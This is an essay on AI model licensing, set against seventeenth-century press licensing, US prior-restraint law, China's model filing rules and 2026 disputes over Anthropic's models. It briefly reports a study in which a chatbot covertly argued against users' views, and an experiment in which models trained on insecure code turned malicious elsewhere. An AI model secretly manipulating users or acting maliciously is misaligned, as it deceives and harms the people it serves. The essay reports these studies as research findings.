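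Robertson's figure is probably the better one, though it still means officials left about 97% of titles alone. Both figures count works that drew official attention, often after printing, rather than refusals. They leave out manuscripts that licensers altered or that authors never submitted.

To look for those missing works, Robertson compares output before and after licensing ended. The press produced an average of 992 titles a year from 1662 to 1679, 1,536 from 1691 to 1694, and 1,896 from 1695 to 1700. The last increase, of 23 per cent, would be expected if licensing had been holding writers back. But output had already risen by 55 per cent between the first two periods, when the same Act was in force, and the legal limit on the number of printers also ended in 1695. The kinds of work that multiplied are better evidence of licensing's effect. Newspapers and magazines on current affairs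 began to grow rapidly in 1695, and controversial religious books, which had been increasing since 1689, increased faster.

Control also varied with the strength of the government. Curelly, in *Silencing the Press/Censors during the English Revolution and the Early Restoration*, counts more than twenty newspaper titles in May 1648, eight months after Parliament passed an ordinance against unlicensed ones. Between November 1655 and March 1659, mostly under Oliver Cromwell, hardly any new papers appeared. McElligott rejects the old picture of control and, in *A New Model of Press Censorship* (2023), calls the newer picture of feeble control fatally flawed. The evidence fits neither picture, since licensers let most books through but did most of their damage in politics, religion and news.

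### Milton's arguments, applied to weapons tests

Milton had a personal reason to write *Areopagitica*. He had published an unlicensed defence of divorce, a preacher had told Parliament that the work should be destroyed, and in August 1644 the Stationers' Company included it in a complaint to the Commons. *Areopagitica* appeared that November, also unlicensed. Four of its arguments are general enough that they could be applied to a test of whether an AI model can help to make weapons.

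Milton doubted that anyone fit to license books would agree to do it. The licenser had to judge authors more learned than himself and spend his days on what Milton called "tedious and unpleasing journey-work". Parliament had 34 licensers, and Dobranski thinks they could have given some tracts only a cursory look. Milton predicted that no man of worth would succeed them, but within about five years he was licensing a government newspaper himself.

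This objection is much weaker against a laboratory-style test, because an examiner can check whether a model can write a working exploit without being wiser than its developer. But someone still has to decide how much danger is too much. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing a risky laboratory task from 5 to 8 per cent. No measurement can settle whether the public should accept that increase, and Milton's doubts about the wisdom of officials apply to whoever decides.

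Milton also believed that truth gains from a contest with error. *Areopagitica* compares truth to a body cut into a thousand pieces, which searchers must gather "limb by limb", and Milton said he could not praise a "cloister'd virtue" that never met its enemy. He thought a careful reader could learn even from a bad book. This argument assumes that bad books do harm by spreading false beliefs, which a better book can correct. But instructions for making a virus are dangerous because they are accurate. A narrower version of the argument still applies to AI models. Outside researchers find faults in a model by using it, and defenders have to study attacks, so there is reason to give both groups access to a model that the regulator has refused to approve for general release.

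The third argument is that, in practice, bad books would get out anyway. Only 20 per cent of the books and pamphlets published in 1644 were in the Stationers' register, and Milton's own were among those published in breach of the order. Suppression could also make a book more desirable. In 1668 the diarist Samuel Pepys paid 24 shillings for a second-hand copy of Hobbes's *Leviathan*, which had once cost 8, because the bishops would not allow a reprint. At three times the price, though, fewer people could afford it, so the bishops had some success. Model weights cost so little to copy that if nine dangerous models in ten stay private and somebody posts the tenth online, the price of the tenth doesn't rise.

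Milton's last objection was that licensing is an insult. It treats authors as schoolboys who can't be trusted without a master, and readers as too weak to face a bad argument. He wanted readers to judge arguments for themselves. Testing models for weapons risks mostly avoids this insult, because the regulator is trying to protect strangers from what a few users might do, not to control what the others believe. A virologist who can't get an answer to a legitimate question may still feel insulted. Giving verified researchers wider access would partly address that complaint.

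Milton's tolerance did not extend to "tolerated Popery, and open superstition" or to anything absolutely impious or evil. Dobranski suggests that the remark about Popery was aimed partly at the elaborate church ritual that Charles I had promoted. Milton also wanted the printer's name registered for every book, and had no objection to burning one that "prov'd a Monster". He never said who would decide that a book was a monster, or how, so his exceptions are about as vague as the standards he attacked.

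Milton seems to have been a lenient licenser. In 1652 a parliamentary committee questioned him about the *Racovian Catechism*, a book that denied the Trinity. A Dutch ambassador recorded that Milton had approved it and had defended himself by saying that men should refrain from forbidding books.

### A refusal over pathogens

Suppose a new model fails an uplift study on making a virus because novices who use it outperform those without it by more than the published limit, and the regulator refuses to allow its release. This decision is about as unlike L'Estrange's press licensing as a refusal can be, because an examiner with the opposite politics should get roughly the same result.

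Refusing to license a model because of a dangerous ability would still keep a good deal of harmless speech from the public. The same model might explain tax law or argue about religion, and a refusal blocks that too. Milton complained that licensers would have to deal with books that were partly useful and partly harmful, but licensers could at least strike out a page. The closest equivalent for a model is to remove or restrict the dangerous ability and test again, which the developer can do only if it knows what failed.

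The power to refuse a license would start to become censorship if the law targeted "harmful biological information" instead of help with making a weapon. That phrase could cover a claim that a pandemic began in a laboratory, or that a vaccine is riskier than officials admit. Some claims of this kind are false and harmful, but to test a model for them, an examiner needs an official answer to compare with the model's, and official answers change. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that said Covid-19 was man-made. It dropped the rule in May, when President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to look again at where the virus came from. Facebook is a private company and was not licensing anyone, but a regulator following the same policy would have failed a model in March for a claim it might have accepted in June.

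### A refusal over political persuasion

Persuasion is a harder case, because AI's ability to persuade is real and measurable. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A regulator who read that might reasonably want to set a limit.

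*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) suggests what could go wrong. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot secretly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, it had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

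Suppose the regulator fails any model that can shift opinion by more than 10 points. That test would reject the open debater but pass the secret manipulator, even though most people would think the manipulator is worse. An effect of 1 point could matter in a close election, and an experiment on one policy can't rule out larger effects elsewhere. Even so, a rule against hidden persuasion would address the deceit directly without limiting how good an argument anyone may hear.

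The 10-point limit measures persuasion the same way for left and right, so its supporters could call it neutral. But persuasion is not a harm in itself. The same skill can get people to vote for a racist, give to a hospital or stop smoking. If the regulator exempts good causes, it has to say which causes are good. Without exemptions, it would block models for arguing too well, even if they persuade people by giving sound evidence.

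One way to check whether a test has become political is to ask whether the decision could change if the model's output took a different side but was otherwise the same. A test of whether a model gives instructions for making a virus passes this check, because such instructions take no side. A judgement that some persuasion is "harmful" will often fail it. A limit on all persuasion passes, but it still gives an official power over how people change their minds.

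### Demands about "woke" answers

American officials have already objected to the political content of models, even without a licensing law. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directed federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The second principle bars developers from slanting answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). A model with a conservative slant would presumably break the rule too, but the order gives only left-wing ideas as an example of dogma.

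This is a purchasing rule, and a government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to decide what others may sell. The order says the federal government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market. It also asks officials to let companies comply by disclosing material such as a model's standing instructions. Still, a developer may not want to maintain versions with different political leanings for the government and the public, so the government's preferences could also shape the public version.

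The same month, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded records from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after some chatbots, asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism, put Trump last. Bailey treated this as possible consumer deception. No one can check such a ranking the way they could check a date or a price, so investigating it is hard to distinguish from objecting to the opinion.

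Neither case involved a power to stop a release. An official who dislikes a model's answers on race, and who also decides when it has passed its hacking test, could delay its release by asking for another round of tests, without ever mentioning race. A company losing millions of dollars a week would soon guess what might speed up approval, and might change the answers without being asked. The dispute over Anthropic's models in June 2026 concerned a reported flaw, not their politics. But because the government's testing framework is secret, outsiders can't easily check what officials take into account.

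### China's filing rules

China openly tests models for political content. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". If a service could sway public opinion or mobilise people, the company must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. This requirement depends on potential influence over the public, and a small model can have as much influence as a large one.

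A technical standard issued in February 2024 set out the assessment and listed 31 risks. The first group included inciting people to subvert state power and damaging the country's image, alongside terrorism and obscenity. A company needed at least 2,000 test questions covering the whole list, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 answers had to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of questions it was supposed to decline. On another list, with questions about China's political system, history and heroes, it could refuse no more than 5 per cent. So a developer couldn't pass by making its model silent on politics, because the model had to discuss the subject and give acceptable answers.

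*China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (Financial Times, 2024) describes one company's experience of the process. An employee said that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear, so the staff consulted other companies, guessed and made adjustments. They passed on the second attempt, after months, an experience probably similar to that of booksellers under L'Estrange.

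China is weak evidence that a safety licence turns into censorship, because its government set out to control political content from the start. It is much better evidence that a precisely drafted standard can still censor. The Chinese standard had a written list of harms and numerical pass marks, two of the protections that reformers usually recommend, but developers still could not legally offer a model that freely criticised the Communist Party.

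### Drafting a narrower power

The contents of the list therefore matter more than its existence. A licensing law could allow refusal only for specified abilities, such as substantial help with biological or chemical weapons or the automated writing of working exploits. Each should be an ability that can cause damage without anyone being persuaded of anything. The law should also forbid refusal because of a model's political, religious, historical or scientific opinions. Only the legislature should be able to add to the list. The Chinese standard shows why, because its first group of risks ended with a catch-all for anything else the law prohibits.

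Publishing the thresholds would improve the licenser's incentives and be fairer to developers. Bohun had no definition of "offensive" to cite, but an examiner who ran the required tests and found the results below the limit would have a defence if the model later did harm. The law could also require the regulator to approve any model that passes. The regulator would have to keep the test questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models on them, but it could still publish the limits.

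Written reasons should name the test, the result and the limit. A regulator can keep details of a weapon in a confidential annex, provided that whoever hears an appeal can read it. Reasons of this kind would make it hard to refuse a model over its politics, as the cases show:

| What the official objects to | Reason he would have to write | Could he refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Help with making a virus | Novices exceeded the published limit | Yes |
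| A claim about how a pandemic began | The model contradicts the official account | No |
| Persuasive political argument | Users changed their minds | No, unless the legislature had listed persuasion |
| "Woke" answers | The model favours an ideology | No, though he could still press the company in other ways |

Drafting helps least with the last row. An official who can delay a release has leverage even if he can't lawfully refuse it, so the law also needs deadlines, and the examiners should have no part in government purchasing. Regular figures on refusals and delays would let legislators see the harm from excessive caution, which is otherwise easy to overlook because the people affected never learn what they missed.

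A closed list may omit a dangerous ability that models later develop, and a regulator that had to wait for Congress to add it could be months too late. The SAFE AI draft's broader blocking power avoids this delay, but its standard is vague. A reasonable compromise would be a temporary power to add new categories, with each addition lapsing after, say, 90 days unless the legislature voted to keep it. Officials would then need to win a vote to keep a category, and opponents could end it by blocking renewal, as the Commons did with press licensing in 1695.

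## What courts allow when permission comes first

The jurist William Blackstone gave the best-known legal statement of the principle missing from the Commons' reasons of 1695. In the fourth volume of his *Commentaries on the Laws of England* (1769), he wrote that the liberty of the press consists in "laying no previous restraints upon publications". People could print what they liked, and the state could prosecute them afterwards if what they printed was criminal. Blackstone had the old licensing system in mind, and he added a footnote on its history. He thought a licenser made one man's prejudices the test of every opinion.

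The First Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1791, bars Congress from abridging freedom of speech or of the press but does not define that freedom. American judges long relied on Blackstone's definition. They have since added strong protection against punishment after publication, but they still treat restraint before publication as more serious.

The Supreme Court made this a working rule in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near published a Minneapolis weekly that mixed antisemitic abuse with charges that officials were protecting gangsters. A judge shut the paper down under a state law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers, and Near could start again only if he convinced the court that the new paper would be acceptable. The Supreme Court struck down the law 5–4. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes quoted Blackstone and treated the Minnesota procedure as censorship.

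Dissenting in Near v. Minnesota, Justice Pierce Butler objected that the state had not required a license. Near had already published nine issues when the state acted, so the restraint was not "previous" in Blackstone's sense. Butler was probably right about Blackstone, but he lost. So if AI models count as speech, an order to withdraw one from the market could be a prior restraint even though the developer had already released it.

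### The bomb article

Hughes allowed exceptions, such as a wartime ban on publishing the sailing dates of troopships. The Court considered national security again in 1971, when the Nixon administration tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The newspapers won. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

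Only one other justice joined Stewart's opinion, so his phrase is better understood as an influential guide to how much the government has to prove. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, instead treats the phrase as the Court's standard.

The hardest case for that standard is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner. He blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly stopping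 the article would take some freedom from the magazine, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

Warren's reasoning closely resembles the safety argument for licensing AI models. Both treat a modest probability of harm as enough to justify restraint because the possible harm is so large. But his order lasted only about six months. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter with similar information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule. The decision does not bind other courts, and Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for restraining publication over a speculative risk, even an existential one.

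A model that helps people make a pathogen resembles Morland's article more than the Pentagon Papers, because the harm would come from using technical information. The government would have a harder case than in 1979 in one respect, since nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do. The hacking tests of 2026 are better evidence than anything available when Mark and Scher wrote, but a working exploit in a laboratory still doesn't show that releasing the model will "surely" cause irreparable damage.

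### A censor with a deadline

American courts have never banned all licensing of expression. Many states and cities once required a board's approval before a film could be shown, and in 1961 the Supreme Court refused to hold that such a requirement was always unconstitutional. The Court set limits on these requirements in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman had shown the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland convicted him, though it admitted that the board would have approved the film.

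The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. Justice William Brennan wrote that "the censor's business is to censor", so a board was likely to care less about free expression than a court would. He required three safeguards:

- The censor has to prove that the law does not protect the film. The exhibitor does not have to prove that it does.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film.
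- The court must then decide quickly.

Maryland had none of these. An exhibitor who disagreed with the board had to start a lawsuit himself, with no assurance of a prompt ruling. Brennan pointed to a New York procedure for obscene books as a possible model. It gave the parties a hearing within a day of joining issue and a decision within two days of the hearing.

Birmingham, Alabama, convicted the civil rights leader Fred Shuttlesworth of marching without a permit, which officials could refuse for reasons as loose as "public welfare" or "morals". In 1969 the Court reversed the conviction and added the requirement that permits of this kind have "narrow, objective, and definite standards".

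The press Act of 1662 would fail all four tests. The American arrangement of 2026 does little better.

| Safeguard | Licensing Act of 1662 | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definite standard | "Offensive" had no definition | The testing framework is secret, and the June letter did not say which military uses were the problem |
| Official bears the burden | The applicant needed the licenser's signature | The June letter took effect at once, leaving Anthropic to seek a licence |
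| Short deadline | None | Up to 30 days for early access; export applications can take 90 days or longer |
| Quick ruling by a court | No appeal from a refusal | No special fast procedure, and the export statute rules out most ordinary review |

The government could answer that early access is voluntary and so restrains nobody, but the June letter makes that less convincing.

Mark and Scher think that Congress could write an approval law with these safeguards, and they are probably right about clear standards, deadlines and appeals. The burden of proof would be harder to include, because approval regulation normally makes the developer show that its product is safe, while *Freedman* makes the censor show that it may lawfully stop the film. If a test for biological risk gave an unclear result, the developer would lose under approval regulation but win under *Freedman*. Review would also take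 longer, since a censor could watch *Revenge at Daybreak* in an evening and an uplift study can't be run that quickly.

Courts relax these requirements when a permit has nothing to do with content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a city could require permits for large events in parks without all of *Freedman*'s safeguards, because the city applied the same rules to everyone. The Court still expected adequate standards and access to a court. A rule that every developer must secure its weights against theft might qualify for the same treatment, but a test of what a model tells people about viruses is much harder to describe as content-neutral.

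### Export licences for encryption

These safeguards matter for AI only if licensing a model means licensing expression. The nearest precedent comes from the 1990s, when the United States controlled the export of strong encryption software as if it were a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it and its source code, the version of a program that people write and read.

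In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, his encryption program. Officials put Snuffle on the Munitions List, so posting it where foreigners could download it would count as exporting arms. He sued in 1995. The trial judge, Marilyn Hall Patel, ruled the following year that source code was speech and that the licensing rules lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. President Clinton then moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, which required licences under its own rules. Patel struck those down too in 1997.

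An appeals panel agreed with her in May 1999, two to one. It noted that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations. Commerce had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but no limit applied after that. Internal appeals had to finish only "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision. Commerce based its June 2026 letter to Anthropic on a later version of the same regulations.

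The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. In January 2000, when online commerce depended on encryption, the government changed its rules to let people post public source code after notifying officials. Bernstein challenged the remaining rules, but a judge dismissed the case in 2003 after the government said it would not enforce them against him. No higher court decided whether the original licensing requirement was constitutional.

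Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, brought a parallel case because he wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he needed no licence to export a printed textbook chapter containing the code, but would need one to export the same chapter in electronic form. He lost in the trial court. In April 2000 a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code, and compared it to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. The court added that judges should consider what the code does when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. It sent the case back to the trial court because the rules had changed.

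Later courts have mostly upheld restrictions on code by focusing on what the code does. In 2001, for example, an appeals court let film studios stop a website from posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, although the court accepted that the program was speech. So the encryption cases help a developer bring a challenge, but the developer may still lose.

### Training code, weights and answers

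A court might treat the parts of an AI model differently, and the training code is the easiest to judge. Engineers write it in ordinary programming languages and discuss it in papers and classes, so Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment to protect it, perhaps less strongly in a company than in a university. That protection would do little to stop a licence for releasing models, since a developer could publish its training code and still need permission to release the model. It would matter a great deal if the government tried to make AI research secret. Mark and Scher regard that as a classic prior restraint, which the government would need hard evidence of the kind of danger Stewart described to justify.

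They expect weights to get no protection because people don't discuss a model's trillions of numbers one by one, and the numbers serve as instructions to a machine. They liken a model to a skyscraper, where the plans are used to communicate with builders but the lift shafts are only functional. Rozenshtein (2024) reaches a similar view in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, distinguishing weights from source code that people use to express ideas to each other.

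Mark and Scher also compare weights to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, and write that the *Bernstein* panel refused to protect object code. But the panel left that question open, because Snuffle's author had not tried to publish any. The fact that people can't read weights can't be decisive either, because the file of an electronic book is also a string of numbers, and banning that file would still be banning a book. The better argument against protecting weights is that they don't store a particular message that somebody wanted to send. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity and have a clear claim to be "pure speech".

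A larger dispute concerns whether a model's answers are speech. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that nobody with First Amendment rights is speaking when a chatbot answers. He reasons that the model has no rights, that its developer built it to produce almost any statement, including many the developer has never thought of or would reject, and that the user asked because he did not know the answer. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* gives the example of ChatGPT naming Paul as the best Beatle, an opinion everyone at OpenAI might reject. It accepts that some laws about outputs could still be unconstitutional.

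Salib's argument is strongest for an answer nobody foresaw and weaker where a developer has deliberately shaped how the model handles a subject. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, compares a developer's choices about training data and guardrails with the editorial choices of social media companies, which the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Frazier (2026) points out in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* that a regulator who made Anthropic rewrite the document that sets out Claude's values would run into this First Amendment problem. But in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a company still expresses anything when it leaves the decisions to an AI tool, and the Court did not answer.

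Another law professor, Eugene Volokh, focuses on the rights of the person who receives a chatbot's answer. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the Post Office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights, but the American readers did. Volokh argues that, for the same reason, people can have a right to read what a chatbot writes. Mark and Scher object that hearing a tree fall doesn't turn the crash into speech. But they expect courts to protect a person who uses a model as a tool for expressing himself.

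Volokh has the better argument for most ordinary uses. A voter who asks a chatbot to explain a tax bill loses much the same thing when the state blocks the answer as when it blocks a pamphlet. If such answers had no protection, officials could remove political criticism from every model without any constitutional limit. But in May 2025, in a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. This was an early ruling by one trial judge in a liability case, so it is weak evidence of how courts would treat a licence.

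The state could sometimes stop an answer even if it were protected. Mark and Scher think a biological weapons test would probably regulate content, so the government would have to show that it had a compelling reason and that the rule was no broader than necessary. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching even peaceful skills to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that an attack was near. The case helps establish the importance of preventing terrorism, but it offers less support for requiring permission in advance, because the ban threatened criminal punishment and did not make teachers apply for a licence.

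They also point out that training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior elsewhere. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some of the models became malicious in conversations that had nothing to do with code. A regulator could therefore require a narrow safety change and unintentionally alter a model's politics, which makes it harder to show that the rule affects no more speech than it needs to.

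Vagle thinks it is unclear whether model weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licence for them. This is sensible, because a scheme without those protections could be struck down in its first lawsuit.

### Lawsuits in 2026

Within two weeks of the June order, a company called Legion Legaltech brought a test case against the government. Its suit, filed on 23 June, argued among other things that Anthropic's models were "informational materials", a category that Congress exempted from some economic sanctions to protect the exchange of ideas. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds further weaknesses in the order. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to nearly all foreign nationals.

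The order also depended on treating a foreigner's access to a model as a "release" of its technology. Under the export rules, giving someone object code inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work backwards from it to the source code. Commerce might reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers (distillation), but Harvard Law Review doubts that this is enough. Weights may get less First Amendment protection because they resemble object code, but that resemblance would also help a developer argue that export law doesn't cover them. The models came back eight days after Legion sued, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide.

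In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He also notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and that officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Such selective treatment could support a claim that the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions.

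Courts had already heard that claim in another dispute. The Pentagon wanted Claude available for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In late February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

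Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government's only justification for the three measures was a four-page memorandum written after two of them had been taken. Officials conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. They said instead that they did not trust Anthropic, citing its hostile statements to the press. Lin held that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its speech and should have given it a chance to respond before acting.

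A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold a parallel exclusion under a different statute. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). The majority also thought Anthropic had received fair notice. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the statute did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

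Lin's ruling remained in effect. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

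The Pentagon was choosing a supplier, which gives it more freedom than a regulator deciding what the public may use. But the two rulings suggest how hard it would be to challenge a politically motivated refusal. Lin had unusually good evidence of motive, since the president had called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" when he announced the ban. A licensing official who gave only technical reasons would leave a court much less evidence of motive, and some judges would defer to those reasons when national security was involved.

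### Where the protection stops

All of this is American law. The European Convention on Human Rights expressly lets states license broadcasters and cinemas, and its court examines prior restraints closely but does not forbid them. China's filing rules face no comparable scrutiny.

In the United States, the government can most easily avoid ordinary procedure by using export controls. The export statute rules out most challenges that aren't based on free speech, so whether a developer has any strong claim may depend on whether its model counts as speech.

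A developer also has to be willing to sue. Anthropic sued in March, after losing its government business. A company that still hopes for contracts and quick approval of its next model has more to lose. OpenAI agreed when officials asked it to limit GPT-5.6. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, thezvi quotes the policy writer Dean Ball asking who outside the laboratories has standing to bring these cases.

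In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission that had no power to ban books sent distributors lists of "objectionable" titles, thanked them for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. One distributor stopped selling the books and did not go to court, but four publishers sued. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this informal pressure was an unconstitutional system of prior restraint.

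A user who lost access to a model could try something similar. He would have to show that officials had threatened the developer rather than persuaded it, which is difficult when their requests are private. He would also need a court to accept Volokh's argument, because a user can't assert the developer's right to speak.

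## How a licence can serve established firms

A company that depends on officials for permission may still benefit overall if the same rules keep its competitors out. The Stationers' Company did so for more than a century. From 1557, the Crown gave the Company exclusive rights, and in return the Company helped the Crown find secret presses.

These payments did not reach everyone in the trade. The Company contained printers, who owned presses, and booksellers, who owned titles and hired printers to produce them. Kazan (2023) points out in *Liberating the Press* that booksellers wanted many printers, because competition kept printing cheap, while printers wanted few, to keep prices high. The legal limit of twenty master printers therefore helped the existing masters. Booksellers gained more from the register and printing patents. Readers, and journeymen who could not open their own shops, were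 worse off under both.

The booksellers also controlled the Company, which had a strict hierarchy. *The Public Sphere and the Emergence of Copyright* (Rose 2009) describes an elite, the livery, whose members could earn far more than ordinary freemen. Members without privileges revolted more than once.

This quarrel led the printers to petition, unsuccessfully, for a company of their own in November 1660. They argued that the existing company hunted for pirated copies and paid little attention to heresy or sedition. The historian J. Walker, whom Kazan quotes, saw a threat in the suggestion that, given a monopoly, the printers would "no longer be under the necessity of earning bread by printing treason". Kazan dates the petition to 1663, so either there were two petitions or one of the dates is wrong. In 1662 the printers got the limit on their numbers, but the booksellers kept the rights to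 the titles.

### Patents, prices and the Company's shares

The most valuable patents covered books that sold year after year. James I granted the Company the sole right to print psalters, primers, almanacs and several other kinds of book. The Company ran this business as a joint stock. Members bought shares and received the profits as dividends, and senior members held the largest shares.

*Reasons humbly offered to be considered before the Act for Printing*, a pamphlet by traders who opposed renewing the 1662 Act in about 1693, says that the stock had paid more than 12 per cent a year for thirty years, when the law capped interest on loans at 6 per cent. It also says that nearly seventy books had gone into one patent and that their prices had more than doubled. The traders thought an almanac could sell at a good profit for a penny, but the Company charged threepence. They reckoned that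 this cost the public at least £1,500 a year. An overcharge of twopence a copy implies annual sales of about 180,000, which is believable because almanacs were among the best-selling books in England.

The traders also said that competition from Oxford's printers had brought book prices down to a third of what the patent holders used to charge. The patent holders then leased the university's printing rights and shut those printers out, leaving 35,000 unfinished Bibles as waste paper.

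These traders wanted to print the patented books themselves, so they had a strong motive to exaggerate. John Locke supported them as a buyer of books, and in a passage that Deazley quotes he called the Company's editions of the classics "scandalously ill printed". His best evidence concerned a fine edition of Cicero that the bookseller Samuel Smith had imported from Holland. The Dutch scholar Gronovius had corrected the text against old manuscripts. The Company claimed the sole right to print Cicero, seized the books and demanded 6s. 8d. for each. This is only one case, and Locke despised the Company, but it shows how a patent could keep out better books as well as cheaper ones.

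The Crown could have granted the patents without a licensing law, but the 1662 Act made them more valuable by adding searches and a penalty for each copy. The traders gave the example of John Jekil, who lost a case over about 25 Bibles. Each volume also contained the Psalms, which were covered by a different patent, so Jekil owed 6s. 8d. twice for every copy. The penalties came to less than £17, but with costs he paid about £50. News of the case frightened other sellers into settling.

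Kazan reports that London had 50 presses in 1695 and 150 by 1705. By 1698 printers had also opened in Bristol, Shrewsbury and Exeter, where the Act had not allowed presses. This is good evidence that the Act had kept people out of the trade, although growing demand for news must also have contributed to the increase. It is weaker evidence that licensing itself kept them out, because the limit on printers and the ban on most provincial presses ended at the same time as licensing. The Statute of Anne later protected property in books by giving authors and booksellers exclusive rights for limited terms, without bringing back licensers to approve the contents.

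### Writing the rules

A licence can favour established firms because they write its rules, because they enforce it against competitors, or because they can afford it and newcomers can't. Each possibility needs its own test for AI licensing, since a law could prevent one without preventing the others.

Firms have the most influence over rules when they know more than officials do. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, assume that regulators of frontier AI have limited expertise and information, and that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. They therefore want the law to begin with broad principles, such as a duty to develop models safely, and to become more specific as officials learn. Because they also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, they want regulators and outside bodies to watch closely how each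 company applies the principles.

Basing licence rules on current industry practice is a sensible way to regulate a young technology, but the largest companies' habits could easily become the standard for everyone. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) expects leading firms' practices to become an industry benchmark, and counts this as a reason to concentrate on those firms. The benchmark could still exclude some competitors. Ball lists user monitoring among the safeguards that a governance system might encourage, but notes that developers of open-weight models often can't do it. A company that sells access through its own servers could recommend compulsory monitoring in good faith, yet the requirement could outlaw a rival's whole way of distributing models. A rule that set a result, such as a limit on how much help a malicious user can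 get, would at least let the rival try to meet it by other means.

According to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026), officials considered a working group of technology executives and civil servants to devise oversight procedures, and briefed leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A regulator has to talk to the companies that build the technology, so these contacts prove little by themselves. But while the framework stays secret, outsiders can't tell whether it favours those three companies over newcomers.

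Ball thinks the main danger may come not from AI companies but from lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies whose livelihoods AI threatens. These groups could press a central regulator to require, for instance, that a licensed professional review a chatbot's legal advice. Ball says the technology industry has rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. But he also observes that large technology firms have been good at turning existing rules to their advantage, and a licence would give them another rule to use.

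### Enforcing them against competitors

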